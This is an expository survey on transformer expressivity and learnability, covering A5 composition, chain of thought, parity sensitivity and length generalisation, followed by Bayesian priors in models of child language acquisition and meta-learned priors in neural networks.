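Keeping track of rearrangements is the standard example of a task that probably lies outside TC0. A5 is the set of 60 ways to rearrange five objects using an even number of swaps. The learner receives a list of n of these rearrangements and must name the one that has the same effect as applying them all in order. A circuit in NC1 can do this by combining neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, so 1,024 rearrangements take ten rounds. No one knows how to do it in a constant number of rounds. A very shallow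 circuit can translate any task in NC1 into this one, so the task is in TC0 only if TC0 and NC1 are the same class.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, compared A5 with two other sets of 60 operations that are known to be in TC0. Z60 works like a clock with 60 positions, so only the total movement matters. In A4×Z5 the order of the operations matters, but a fixed number of counting stages can handle it. The researchers trained small four-layer transformers on each task, some to answer directly and some to write the running result after every operation. The table gives percentage accuracy on lists of 128 operations.

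| Task | In TC0? | Direct answer | Running results written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| A4×Z5 | Yes | 25 | 100 |
| A5 | Only if TC0 = NC1 | 1.7 (chance) | 100 |

The A5 result is what the theory predicts, but the A4×Z5 result makes it harder to interpret. On A4×Z5, the models computed the part of the answer that depends only on how many times each element appears in the input, which narrows the 60 possibilities to four, and guessed among those. No part of the answer in A5 depends only on these counts, so the same strategy does no better than chance. Since training failed to find a solution for A4×Z5 that the hypothesis class contains, it might have failed on A5 in the same way even without a hard limit.

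Varying the depth gives more direct evidence that the number of steps is bounded. He and colleagues trained models on A5 with the correct running result as a target at every position, so that a weak training signal could not explain a failure. Models with two layers followed the running result for about 8 operations, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight for about 110. For the two shallower models, the number of operations levelled off as the lists grew longer.

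### Written steps enlarge the class

In chain of thought, a model writes intermediate text before its answer. Each token it writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so writing T tokens gives it T passes in sequence instead of one. On A5, each pass only has to combine the last running result with the next rearrangement.

Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the theorems on how much this adds. The results in the table assume about log n bits of precision. The rows for n tokens and for a power of n also assume a simplified form of attention that averages only the highest-scoring positions.

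| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Nothing outside TC0 |
| About n | Every task solvable in linear time, and none that needs more than quadratic time |
| Up to a power of n | Exactly P, the tasks a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of n |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can |

In the proofs for long chains, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each generated token records one step of the machine. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the head's past movements to get its current position, finds the most recent step at which the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote at that step.

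The hard limit therefore depends on both the model and the procedure used to run it. With the same weights, a model can compute a much larger class of functions when it can write a chain of thought first than when it must answer immediately. This gain comes from the chain's content, as He and colleagues prove. If the finished chain is replaced with text that does not depend on it, the whole procedure uses only a constant number of passes and can be no more accurate than a constant-depth circuit. In the A5 experiment, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent when filler tokens, random tokens or a template replaced the chain.

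Larger models showed a similar drop, but it is weaker evidence for the circuit limit. With its full chain, Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, solved 62 per cent of A5 problems with four operations and 29 per cent of those with eight. Without a chain, it never exceeded 3 per cent, but it did just as badly on Z60, which is inside TC0. The theorem is also about growing inputs, so it can't explain failure on a list of only four operations.

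With long enough chains of thought, a transformer's hypothesis space excludes very little. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) observe in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that attention and reasoning modes are moving leading models towards universal computation.

### Which limits rest on conjectures

Most of the limits on what transformers can compute assume something that nobody has proved.

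| Claim | Assumption | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One pass at constant precision cannot compute parity at every length | None | Proved |
| One pass at log precision cannot solve A5 at every length | TC0 ≠ NC1 | Open in September 2026 |
| Some task in P needs more than one pass at log precision | TC0 ≠ P | Open in August 2026 |
| Chains of polynomial length cannot solve the hardest problems in NP | P ≠ NP | Open in December 2026 |

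*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026) describes the separation of constant-depth circuits (TC0) from logarithmic-depth circuits (NC1) as widely believed but unproven. The mathematical results that attracted the most attention in autumn 2026 did not settle the question. In October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, and *Open No More* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, highlights three from theoretical computer science. The most closely related is a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, which does not separate TC0 from NC1. In December, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the same blog's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) named P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

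Some unconditional limits exist for transformers with growing precision. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) credits Chen, Peng and Wu with the first such limits for decoder-only transformers, the kind used in language models, where each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The paper extends their work by proving that constant-depth transformers need a large width to compute a certain function. This limit applies to networks of a given size, and a wide enough network can compute the function. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that a comparable result for transformers in which every position can attend to every other would be a breakthrough in circuit theory, which may be why none exists.

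Other bounds relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis or its strong form. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a certain kind of logical formula, takes exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it, as did Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), so the strong form is false too. The strong form had implied, for example, that finding two vectors at right angles among n takes close to n² steps, and theorists had used similar reasoning to argue that attention cannot run much faster than quadratic time.

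Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) cautions that such bounds may still be true, although the argument for them no longer holds. The new algorithm also changes nothing in practice, since Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The circuit-class limits on transformers do not depend on either hypothesis, because they concern depth, not running time. He and colleagues name the separation of NC1 from TC0 as their only unproved assumption.

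### Parity: representable but hard to learn

Parity, which depends on whether the number of ones in the input is odd, lies in TC0. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer by hand that computes it, but they could not find such a solution by training. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this failure by connecting parity's sensitivity to its input bits with the shape of the loss.

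A function's average sensitivity is the number of single-bit changes to an input string that would change the output, averaged over all strings of a given length.

| Function | Average sensitivity, 3 bits | Growth with n bits |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | Stays at 1 |
| Majority | 1.5 | Proportional to √n |
| Parity | 3 | Equal to n |

Attention makes high sensitivity difficult because it averages over positions. Changing one bit among n normally changes the result by an amount of order 1/n. A transformer learns the first-bit function easily because it can give most of the weight to one position. Parity depends on every position, and a transformer cannot give most of the weight to all of them at once. To compute parity, it must therefore amplify tiny differences enough to flip the output.

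One source of amplification is large weights. The other is layer normalisation, which divides the numbers at each position by their standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.01, the division multiplies small differences by 100. Hahn and Rofin define the blow-up of a network as, roughly, the product of the largest such multipliers across its layers, and prove that

C × (average squared blow-up) ≥ S/√(n log n) − H/n

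where S is the average sensitivity, H is the number of attention heads per layer and C depends mainly on the size of the weights. For parity, the first term on the right is about 5 for 100 bits and 33 for 10,000, so either the weights or the blow-up must keep growing with the length of the input. For majority it does not grow.

A solution that depends on this amplification is fragile. If a small random change to the weights adds independent variation of 0.1 to numbers whose standard deviation was 0.01, the multiplier falls from 100 to about 10, and the network is no longer sensitive enough to compute parity. Hahn and Rofin measure fragility by the average squared change in the output when the weights move a small distance in a random direction. If the outputs are −1 and +1 and the network is much wider than it is deep, this change is at least about S/n for sufficiently long inputs, however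 small the movement. For parity, S/n is 1, which is also the squared error of a network that has learned nothing and always outputs 0. On long inputs, even a tiny random movement therefore leaves the parity network no more accurate than that one.

Transformer weights that compute parity on long strings lie in extremely narrow minima of the loss. These minima take up little of the parameter space, so random weights seldom fall in them, and gradient descent tends to settle in flatter regions. This is a soft bias of the architecture. Recurrent networks, which read one bit at a time and update an internal state, learn parity easily.

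Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with string length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower for the first-bit, majority and mean functions, and increased little with length. When networks learned parity on 25 bits, sharpness jumped as the loss fell to zero. They also trained transformers on some of the 1,024 possible inputs to random ten-bit functions. The full functions the networks learned were less sensitive than the originals, and sensitivity was lower when the networks had less training data.

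Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty. If the network writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, each new token depends only on the previous token and one input bit. With these steps, sharpness stayed low even for strings of around 300 bits. Parity benefits from a chain of thought even though a log-precision transformer can represent it without one.

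The theory describes the loss around a solution but not the path that training takes, and it covers only very long inputs and transformers in which every position can attend to every other. Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that the link between sharpness and good generalisation on real data is also uncertain. Later work has extended the idea. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) finds that sensitivity also grows in proportion to input length for multiplication and the median, both of which are in TC0. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that functions that combine more input bits require larger weights and a more sharply curved loss.

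### Parity with noise and hidden bits

Paren's experiments, published in October 2026, compare a small transformer with a multilayer perceptron on a harder version of the task for short strings. The label is the parity of half of the bits, and the network must learn from examples which half. With 18 bits, there are 48,620 possible halves.

The table shows the transformer's accuracy on 18 bits, where guessing scores 50%. In the fixed condition, training lasted up to 10,000 steps regardless of the number of examples. In the scaled condition, the number of steps grew from 3,000 to 100,000 as the number of examples increased.

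| Training examples | Fixed: training | Fixed: test | Scaled: training | Scaled: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 | 53.7 | 81.7 | 49.4 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 75.7 | 86.7 | 70.5 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 79.2 | 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the network memorised its training data and learned nothing useful. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, it could not fit the training data. Increasing the steps to 100,000 brought a perfect score, so the earlier failure came from too little training rather than from a limit on what the network can compute. The two conditions are identical at 8,000 examples, so the difference in that row presumably reflects variation between runs.

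More varied data generally slowed the transformer's training. On 22 bits, it reached a training accuracy of 77.1 per cent with 240,000 examples, but 90.4 per cent with 24,000 examples and a tenth of the steps. By contrast, with 10,000 steps the perceptron reliably learned 16 bits from 8,000 examples and 22 bits from 80,000.

Paren also gave some training examples wrong labels. The transformer was more robust to this noise, while the perceptron often memorised the wrong labels. The perceptron did better on large parities when few labels were wrong, especially with more data. Paren attributes these differences to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and, unlike the perceptron, was regularised with weight decay and dropout.

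Even so, with enough data, both networks learned parity instead of just memorising their training examples. They learned the 16-bit version perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. Transformers may be biased against parity relative to less sensitive functions, but they still favour it over an arbitrary list of labels.

### Longer inputs than in training

Length generalisation means doing well on inputs longer than any in the training data. It depends entirely on the learner's bias, because training data with strings of up to 40 bits, for example, are consistent with both parity and a function that matches parity up to that length and then differs.

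Hahn and Rofin's theorem predicts which of these functions a transformer will learn. A transformer can compute parity at all input lengths, but any deviation from the exact weights causes it to fail on long enough inputs. Training never reaches those weights exactly, so a trained network should work up to some length and then fail. The theorem predicts no such failure for the first-bit or majority functions, whose sensitivity grows more slowly than input length.

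This agrees with studies from 2020 to 2023, in which transformers generalized to longer inputs on majority but not on parity, while recurrent networks succeeded on parity. The theory came after those results, so they support it less strongly than a successful new prediction would. Hahn and Rofin's own experiments trained and evaluated each network at a single length, which tests the claim about sharpness but not the one about longer inputs.

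Another formal account is based on whether a short program can solve the task, rather than on sensitivity. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. It cannot serve as a guide to what transformers learn, because parity has a simple RASP program that works at every length. In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed a more restricted version, RASP-L, and conjectured that transformers generalize to longer inputs when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. They suggested that parity may have no such program. Hahn and Rofin object that nobody yet understands well what RASP-L can express, which makes the conjecture hard to apply to new tasks.

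Both accounts explain length generalisation by which solutions in the class training prefers. On tasks such as A5, the circuit limit adds a second obstacle. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no weights give the right answer in one pass at every length, so a better preference within the class would not be enough.

### Sorting failures

A network may get a task wrong because its hypothesis space doesn't contain the right function. The space may also contain the function but the network disfavours it, so training finds a different one or takes too long. Or the network may favour the right function but have too few examples to identify it.

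| Failure | What happens with more data and training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not representable | Errors remain on long enough inputs | A5 in one pass, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Representable but disfavoured | Improvement is slow, or training settles on another function | A4×Z5 in one pass; parity on long strings |
| Favoured but short of data | Test accuracy rises to meet training accuracy | Hidden 18-bit parity with 2,400 examples |

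An experimenter can start by comparing training accuracy with test accuracy. If training accuracy is high and test accuracy is low, the next step is to add examples and lengthen training in proportion, since a transformer given more examples without more training can look incapable. If training accuracy is low, the first step is to train for longer. There is no sharp line between a disfavoured function and a shortage of data, because a function with a lower prior probability needs more data to become more probable than the alternatives.

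If neither helps, the next question is whether any set of weights solves the task. Finding one is enough to show that a solution exists, whether it was trained or constructed by hand, as with parity. Failed training runs can't prove that there is no solution, however many there are. That requires a mathematical argument, and the available ones concern inputs of unlimited length. An experimenter can test whether a limit already matters at a particular length by varying the number of layers, as He et al. did, and checking whether the point of failure moves with it.

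Letting a model write intermediate steps is often the best remedy for a failure, but it is a poor test of whether the model was unable to represent the solution or only failed to learn it. Intermediate steps both enlarge the hypothesis space and make each step less sensitive to the input, and so easier to learn. In the experiments with 60 operations, they raised accuracy to 100 per cent both on A5, which the model probably cannot solve in one pass, and on A4×Z5, which it can.

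## Bayesian priors in models of human learning

Long before transformers existed, linguists had to distinguish what a learner cannot represent from what it merely disfavours. Children hear a finite sample of sentences, and adults seldom correct the children's grammar, yet children learn to speak much like the people around them. One tradition explains this with a hard limit on the grammars a child can consider. Bayesian models replace most of that limit with a prior, and some researchers have since tried to build the same priors into neural networks.

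### Gold's theorem

In 1967, E. Mark Gold published the best-known mathematical argument for a limit. In Gold's set-up, a language is a set of sentences. The learner hears sentences from one language in any order, possibly with repeats, and every sentence appears at least once. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is hearing. It succeeds if it eventually reaches the right guess and never changes it. To learn a class of languages, it must succeed on every language in the class, whatever the order of the sentences.

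Suppose language 1 contains "good" and "very good", language 2 adds "very very good", and so on. One further language allows any number of "very"s. No single learner can learn every language in this class. A hostile teacher can present sentences from language 1 until the learner settles on it, then add the extra sentence from language 2, and repeat this for each language in turn. If the learner settles on each one, it changes its guess forever and never learns the unlimited language, even though the sentences it hears are exactly those of that language. If it fails to settle on one of them, the teacher keeps presenting sentences from that language and the learner never learns it.

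Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, corrects several misreadings of this result. The theorem covers every possible learner, including those that prefer simpler hypotheses or treat the absence of an expected sentence as evidence. In Gold's set-up, a soft bias therefore cannot replace a hard limit. Excluding the unlimited language makes the class learnable, because the learner can always guess the smallest language that contains every sentence it has heard. If the learner merely prefers smaller languages, it never settles on the unlimited one. Learnability depends on how the languages overlap, and Johnson notes that even an infinite class is trivially learnable if no two of its languages share a sentence.

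Noam Chomsky posited a limit of the required kind, an innate "universal grammar" that constrained the space of possible human languages (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). In a 1981 version of the theory, the principles are universal and the child has to learn only the values of a set of parameters. Thirty yes-or-no parameters would still allow about a billion grammars, but Gold's argument does not apply to any finite class because it needs an infinite series of nested languages.

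Johnson doubts that the theorem shows children need such a limit. Gold's criterion requires a learner to succeed on every ordering of the sentences but sets no deadline. Children hear only ordinary speech and learn their language within a few years, after about 4.3 million sentences by one estimate. A class of languages could be learnable under Gold's criterion but not under children's conditions, or the reverse. The theorem also doesn't show whether a limit would have to be innate.

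### Evidence from absence

The hostile teacher can withhold a sentence indefinitely, so the learner can infer nothing from its absence. Absence becomes evidence if speakers produce sentences at random with stable frequencies. Suppose speakers of the unlimited language add each further "very" with a probability of one half, so that one sentence in eight has three or more. If a learner hears 100 sentences and none has more than two, those sentences are about 630,000 times more probable under language 2 than under the unlimited language. A learner that began with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the unlimited language would favour language 2 after 52 such sentences.

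The prior is needed in the opposite case, when the sentences come from the unlimited language. In 100 such sentences, the longest run of "very"s will probably be about six. Language 6 fits these data about 2.2 times better than the unlimited language does, because it assigns no probability to longer sentences. A learner that considered only fit would pick whichever limited language ended at the longest sentence so far, and would never settle on one language. A prior that gives the unlimited language ten times the weight of language 6 prevents this. Any prior must eventually do something similar, because the probabilities of infinitely many limited languages must shrink towards zero for their sum to be at most one.

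*Complexity in Language Acquisition* (Clark and Lappin, 2013) criticizes arguments from the lack of correction for typically neglecting the probabilistic nature of learning. Children evidently learn some things from not hearing certain sentences. For example, English speakers accept "I like to sing" and "I enjoy singing" but not "I enjoy to sing" (Vitányi and Chater, 2017, *Identification of Probabilities*), and no innate principle could plausibly single out the verb "enjoy".

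James Horning gave the first major positive result in 1969, for probabilistic context-free grammars. In a context-free grammar, a rule such as "a noun phrase can be an article and a noun" applies wherever a noun phrase occurs, so phrases can nest inside one another. A probabilistic version also gives each rule a frequency. Horning showed that a learner who hears independent random sentences from one such grammar, and starts with a prior that favours simpler grammars, settles on the right grammar with probability one. The hostile teacher's sequences have probability zero when sentences are drawn at random.

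Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011), in *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition*, tried to remove the restriction to one type of grammar. They announced a theorem for any language whose sentence probabilities a computer could calculate. Their learner works through a numbered list of candidate distributions and always guesses the first one that the observed frequencies have not yet ruled out. The frequencies eventually rule out every wrong candidate listed before the true one, leaving the true one as the learner's guess.

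The theorem is too strong as stated. In *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard*, Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues (2014) proved that no algorithm can identify every computable distribution, even when the only candidates are biased coins. The usual obstacle in such problems is that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will keep producing output or get stuck. Vitányi and Chater's corrected version requires the candidates to come from a set that a program can list, or whose complement it can list. For example, an algorithm can identify any coin whose bias is a fraction. Probabilistic learners therefore still rely on a limit on the candidates, though a far looser one than universal grammar. They also rely on an assumption about how speakers choose sentences, and real sentences are not independent.

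None of these theorems limits how long learning can take, so Hsu and colleagues also estimated how long particular rules would take to learn. A rule that forbids something makes the grammar longer but the description of the data shorter. English speakers say "donate money to the hospital" but not "donate the hospital money", although "give" allows both orders. Suppose the extra rule for "donate" adds 100 bits to the grammar. If "give" takes the second order two-thirds of the time, a learner without the rule would expect "donate" to take the first order only one-third of the time, so the rule saves 1.6 bits each time "donate" appears. After 64 occurrences, the total savings exceed the 100 bits added. If "give" took the second order only a tenth of the time, this would take 658 occurrences.

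They compared such estimates for 15 constructions with grammaticality ratings from 200 native speakers. The easier a rule should have been to learn, the more clearly people rejected violations of it. The correlation was 0.67 for one set of sentences and 0.63 for another. A measure based only on how often each construction occurs had correlations of 0.43 and 0.38.

The ideal learner does worst on a rule that nativist linguists have long attributed to an innate principle, which is awkward for the theory. It needs 3,800 years to learn that "want to" cannot contract in "Who do you wanna win the championships?". Assuming a much smaller initial grammar only halves the time. Hsu and colleagues treat the figures as a ranking, not as real durations. Their method also requires the evidence from one construction to justify the whole rule, whereas a child might learn the rule as a consequence of something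 more general.

### A prior over whole grammars

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, examined that possibility using an example from English. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front and ask, "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" A child who had heard only simple pairs, such as "The boy is smiling" and "Is the boy smiling?", might conclude that the first "is" moves. The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause, so the child must treat "the boy who is smiling" as a unit. Chomsky suggested that a person might go through life without hearing a sentence that distinguishes the two rules. Children between three and five nevertheless form the correct questions.

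Perfors and colleagues asked whether a learner could discover from ordinary speech that sentences consist of nested phrases. They distinguished the grammars a learner can represent from the grammars it expects, which nativist arguments often merge. If a learner can only check whether a hypothesis is consistent with the data, the obvious way to guide it is to limit what it can represent. A Bayesian learner can instead represent several types of grammar and compare their probabilities.

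One study took a corpus of speech addressed to a child, replaced the words with their parts of speech, and counted each resulting sentence pattern once. The candidate grammars included a plain list of patterns, regular grammars (which build a sentence from left to right without reusable nested phrases), and context-free grammars. The prior favoured shorter grammars, whether or not they were hierarchical. The likelihood favoured grammars that put less probability on patterns absent from the corpus.

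A small invented language illustrates this comparison. Its noun phrases have ten forms, and every sentence is a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, which gives 100 patterns. Each entry in a grammar takes 20 bits. A list needs one entry per pattern heard. A left-to-right grammar needs 21 entries, because it describes the noun phrase once before the verb and again after it. A nested grammar needs 11 entries, because it describes the noun phrase once and uses it twice. The table gives the size of each grammar plus the bits needed to specify the patterns heard.

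| Grammar | Total bits, 5 patterns heard | Total bits, all 100 heard |
|---|---|---|
| List of patterns | 112 | 2,664 |
| Left-to-right | 453 | 1,084 |
| Nested | 253 | 884 |

With five patterns, the list is the most probable. With all 100, the nested grammar leads the left-to-right one by 200 bits, or odds of 2^200 to 1. A prior of a million to one against nested grammars would have reduced that lead by only 20 bits.

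Perfors and colleagues found the same kind of reversal. Simpler grammars did better on small samples of the most frequent patterns, but a context-free grammar did best on the full corpus. That grammar also accepted the complex questions that distinguish the right rule from its rivals, although the corpus contained none. The evidence for the right rule came from other sentences in the corpus, because a grammar that describes phrases compactly also determines how questions are formed.

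Perfors and colleagues show that an ideal learner need not prefer hierarchical grammars in advance, provided it can represent them. They accept, for the sake of argument, that a learner can acquire only structures it can represent. They wrote the space of grammars themselves and included hierarchical ones. According to Robert Berwick and Chomsky, much work of this kind misses the original point of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. McCoy, Grant and colleagues (2020) raise a more practical objection in *Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning*, which is that a fixed representation can be too restrictive to cover all possible languages. A modeller can loosen it by letting the learner build grammars from a few basic programming operations that can express any computation, but the search for a good grammar then becomes much harder.

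Neural networks can also benefit from indirect evidence, without needing a list of grammars. Early recurrent networks that learned to turn statements into questions moved the first "is" in the sentence. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2025 experiment by Ahuja and colleagues in which a more realistic training objective led models to learn the hierarchical rule from the same data, and they connect this result with Bayesian learning from indirect evidence.

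### How weak priors produce near-universal patterns

In *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (2007), Simon Kirby, Mike Dowman and Thomas Griffiths modelled a chain of Bayesian learners in which each one learns from the sentences of the one before. They showed that a weak preference for a property can make it almost as common among languages as it would be if people could not learn a language without it. People may therefore be able to learn a language that lacks a property nearly all languages share.

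Suppose speakers of language A use one word order 90 per cent of the time, and speakers of language B use the opposite order equally often. Each learner hears two sentences from a parent, has a prior of 60 per cent for A, and adopts the more probable language. If both sentences have the same order, the learner adopts the language that favours it. If they differ, the evidence cancels out and the learner adopts A because of the prior. A child of an A speaker therefore adopts B only if both sentences use B's usual order, which happens 1 per cent of the time. A child of a B speaker adopts A unless both sentences use B's usual order, so the chance of switching is 19 per cent. In the long run, 95 per cent of learners speak A.

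A prior of 51 or 98 per cent would give exactly the same result. The frequency of a pattern across languages can therefore show the direction of a bias but almost nothing about its strength. This conclusion depends on learners choosing the most probable language. If each learner instead picks a language at random in proportion to its posterior probability, the chain settles at the prior, and only 60 per cent speak A.

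Language variation fits soft biases fairly well. McCoy and colleagues note that almost all proposed universals have exceptions. Languages generally allow syllables that begin with a consonant, but some linguists argue that Arrernte, an Australian language, does not. People can also learn "unnatural" artificial languages in the laboratory.

### Putting a prior into a network

McCoy and colleagues used meta-learning to give a network a chosen bias without changing its architecture. They searched for starting weights from which the network could quickly learn any language in a given family. For each language, drawn from a set of 20,000 artificial ones, they trained the network on 100 examples, measured its error on 100 others, and adjusted the starting weights so that the same training would have produced a lower error. They then discarded the trained network and moved on to the next language.

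The languages differed in how they build syllables. Each has its own ranking of four constraints: syllables should begin with a consonant, syllables should not end with a consonant, speakers should not insert sounds, and speakers should not delete sounds. One language leaves the input "kep" unchanged, another drops the final consonant to give "ke", and a third adds a vowel to give "ke.pa". The network had to produce the right output for new inputs.

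After 100 examples of an unfamiliar language from this family, a recurrent network with the meta-learned starting weights was right 98.8 per cent of the time. The same network with random starting weights was right 6.5 per cent of the time. Both had the same hypothesis space and learning procedure, so the difference must come from the preferences encoded in their starting weights.

The starting weights did not rule out any language. McCoy and colleagues measured how many examples the networks needed to reach 95 per cent accuracy on other kinds of language. The meta-learned network needed 5.6 times as many examples for languages with altered demands as for languages with the familiar ones, while the random network needed 1.2 times as many. When a language's ranking changed from one type of input to another, the meta-learned network needed 97 times as many examples as it did for languages with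 one consistent ranking. The random network needed 3.6 times as many, so it already had some preference for consistency.

The bias was also less abstract than the theory behind it, in which the four demands apply to inputs of any length. Meta-learning had used inputs of up to five sounds. When the new examples had at most four sounds, the network extended the pattern to length five with high accuracy. When they had up to five, its accuracy on length six was only 59 per cent.

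McCoy and Griffiths (2025) went further by copying a Bayesian model's prior into a neural network. They sampled artificial languages from the prior and meta-trained the network on them, a process they call distillation. The network learned formal patterns from few examples, as the Bayesian model does. It could also learn aspects of English syntax from naturally occurring sentences, which is very hard for Bayesian models because their representations are restricted.

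A cruder method is to train a network on artificial data first and then on a real language. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, did this with transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2. Each model first trained on a billion tokens from one of four artificial languages with 500 symbols. In the nested language, every opening symbol had a matching closing symbol, and pairs could sit inside one another but never cross. In the crossing language, pairs could overlap freely, but the distances between partners had the same distribution as in the nested language. A third language repeated each block of ten random symbols, and the last had no structure. The models then trained on Wikipedia text in English, Japanese or Basque.

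In all three languages, crossing pairs gave the best predictions, followed by nested pairs, repetition and random symbols. This conflicts with an influential hypothesis that recursion is the essential bias for learning language, which predicts that nested pairs would come first. Letting 1 per cent of the symbols in the nested language cross lowered perplexity by an average of 5 points, and letting 10 per cent cross lowered it by 9. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is.

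Later work found nesting more important. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Michael Hu, Jackson Petty and colleagues found that artificial languages with hierarchical dependencies were the most helpful to train on first. A model with a billion parameters trained first on such a language reached the same loss on natural language with a third fewer training tokens overall. They also found modest support for the idea that the artificial language should be one a transformer can compute, so a hard limit may affect which preferences can be taught.

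These experiments measure what helps a transformer, and Papadimitriou and Jurafsky say the results prove nothing about people. Perplexity on Wikipedia is also a coarse measure, because it doesn't show which aspects of the languages the models learned better.

### Stated and induced priors

Futrell and Mahowald's comparison of networks' soft constraints to Bayesian priors holds better in some respects than in others.

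| | Bayesian grammar learner | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the prior | The modeller states it | Architecture and starting weights induce it |
| What it covers | Grammars | Weights, and functions through them |
| What has zero probability | Grammars outside the stated space | Functions that no weights compute |
| Updating | Bayes' rule, usually approximated | Gradient steps to a single set of weights |
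| Order of the data | Irrelevant if sentences are independent | Can change the result |

The first difference affects what each kind of model can explain. When a model with a stated prior succeeds, the modeller knows which assumptions were enough, whereas researchers still have to find out which assumptions a successful network relied on. Distillation narrows this gap because the modeller at least knows which languages shaped the starting weights, but the failure at length six shows that a network can acquire a different prior from the one intended.

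The network's prior is over weights, so it favours some grammars over others only indirectly. A short grammar may correspond to a rare setting of the weights, as the simple rule for parity does in a transformer. Changing how the network encodes its input could change how it ranks grammars, even if the linguist's notation stays the same. Bayesian models have a similar weakness, because a grammar's length depends on the modeller's choice of notation, but readers can inspect that choice.

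The effect of order is easiest to see with a single weight. Suppose a network's prediction equals its weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway to the target at each training step. The weight ends at 2 if the targets are 0 and then 4, but at 1 if they are 4 and then 0. A Bayesian learner with a normal prior centred on 0 and noise of the same variance ends at 1.33 in either order. Shuffling the data and making many passes with small steps reduce the effect in networks but may not remove it.

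Pretraining on artificial languages depends on this sensitivity to order, since the artificial data act as a prior only because they come first. A Bayesian learner that treated the parentheses and the Wikipedia text as one collection of independent examples would reach the same conclusion in either order, but a transformer that saw the parentheses last would probably model English poorly. The sampling experiments with small networks did not settle the separate dispute over whether ordinary training still chooses functions in roughly the proportions of a Bayesian posterior.

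Implemented Bayesian models also fall short of the ideal in the table. They can't score every grammar, so they search only some of them and may miss the best one. Children forget much of what they hear and may well be sensitive to its order. If they are, the network's sensitivity to order would make it a closer match to children in that respect than the Bayesian ideal.

### Trading simplicity against evidence

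A Bayesian learner with a simplicity prior should change its mind at a predictable point. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether networks do. An ideal compressor chooses the rule that minimises

total bits = L(rule) + N × (bits per label)

where L is the length of the rule's description, N is the number of training examples, and the last term is the average cost of encoding a label with the rule's help. If L is the negative logarithm of the prior, this is the same as choosing the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. A complicated rule has a high fixed cost and a low cost per example, so it wins only when N is large enough.

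In their first task, a network classified coloured handwritten digits by whether they were at least 5. The digit's shape always determined the correct label. Its colour was easier to use but matched the label only 75 per cent of the time, leaving 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. If the rule for shapes took 810 bits more to describe than the rule for colours, the compressor would switch from colour to shape at 1,000 images.

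In the second task, the alternative to shape was a more complex cue. Shape now predicted the label correctly only 85 per cent of the time. A column of pixels at the edge of the image showed one of 100 patterns. Half the patterns meant that one colour code applied, and the other half meant that the code was reversed. A network that memorised the patterns could combine them with the colour to predict every label. The compressor should use shape when it has a moderate amount of data and stop using it when it has more.

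Networks with two hidden layers followed both paths. Marty and colleagues varied how reliable the features were and how many patterns the network would have to memorise. The predicted switching points were close to those of trained networks, with a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched to shape earlier when colour was less reliable, and switched away from it later when there were more patterns. In the second task, more data therefore led the network away from shape, which would still work if the colour codes changed.

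The agreement is not fully independent. Marty and colleagues could not calculate the shortest description of each rule, so they estimated its complexity from how quickly the same kind of network learned that feature when nothing else in the images was informative. A feature therefore counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples. The experiment shows that learning curves for separate features predict which one a network will rely on when they compete. It does not show that the network's prior matches any measure of simplicity defined independently of networks. A stricter test would fix the complexity of each rule in advance, as Perfors and colleagues did for grammars. The networks were also small and the images artificial, because the method requires training a new network for every size of data set.

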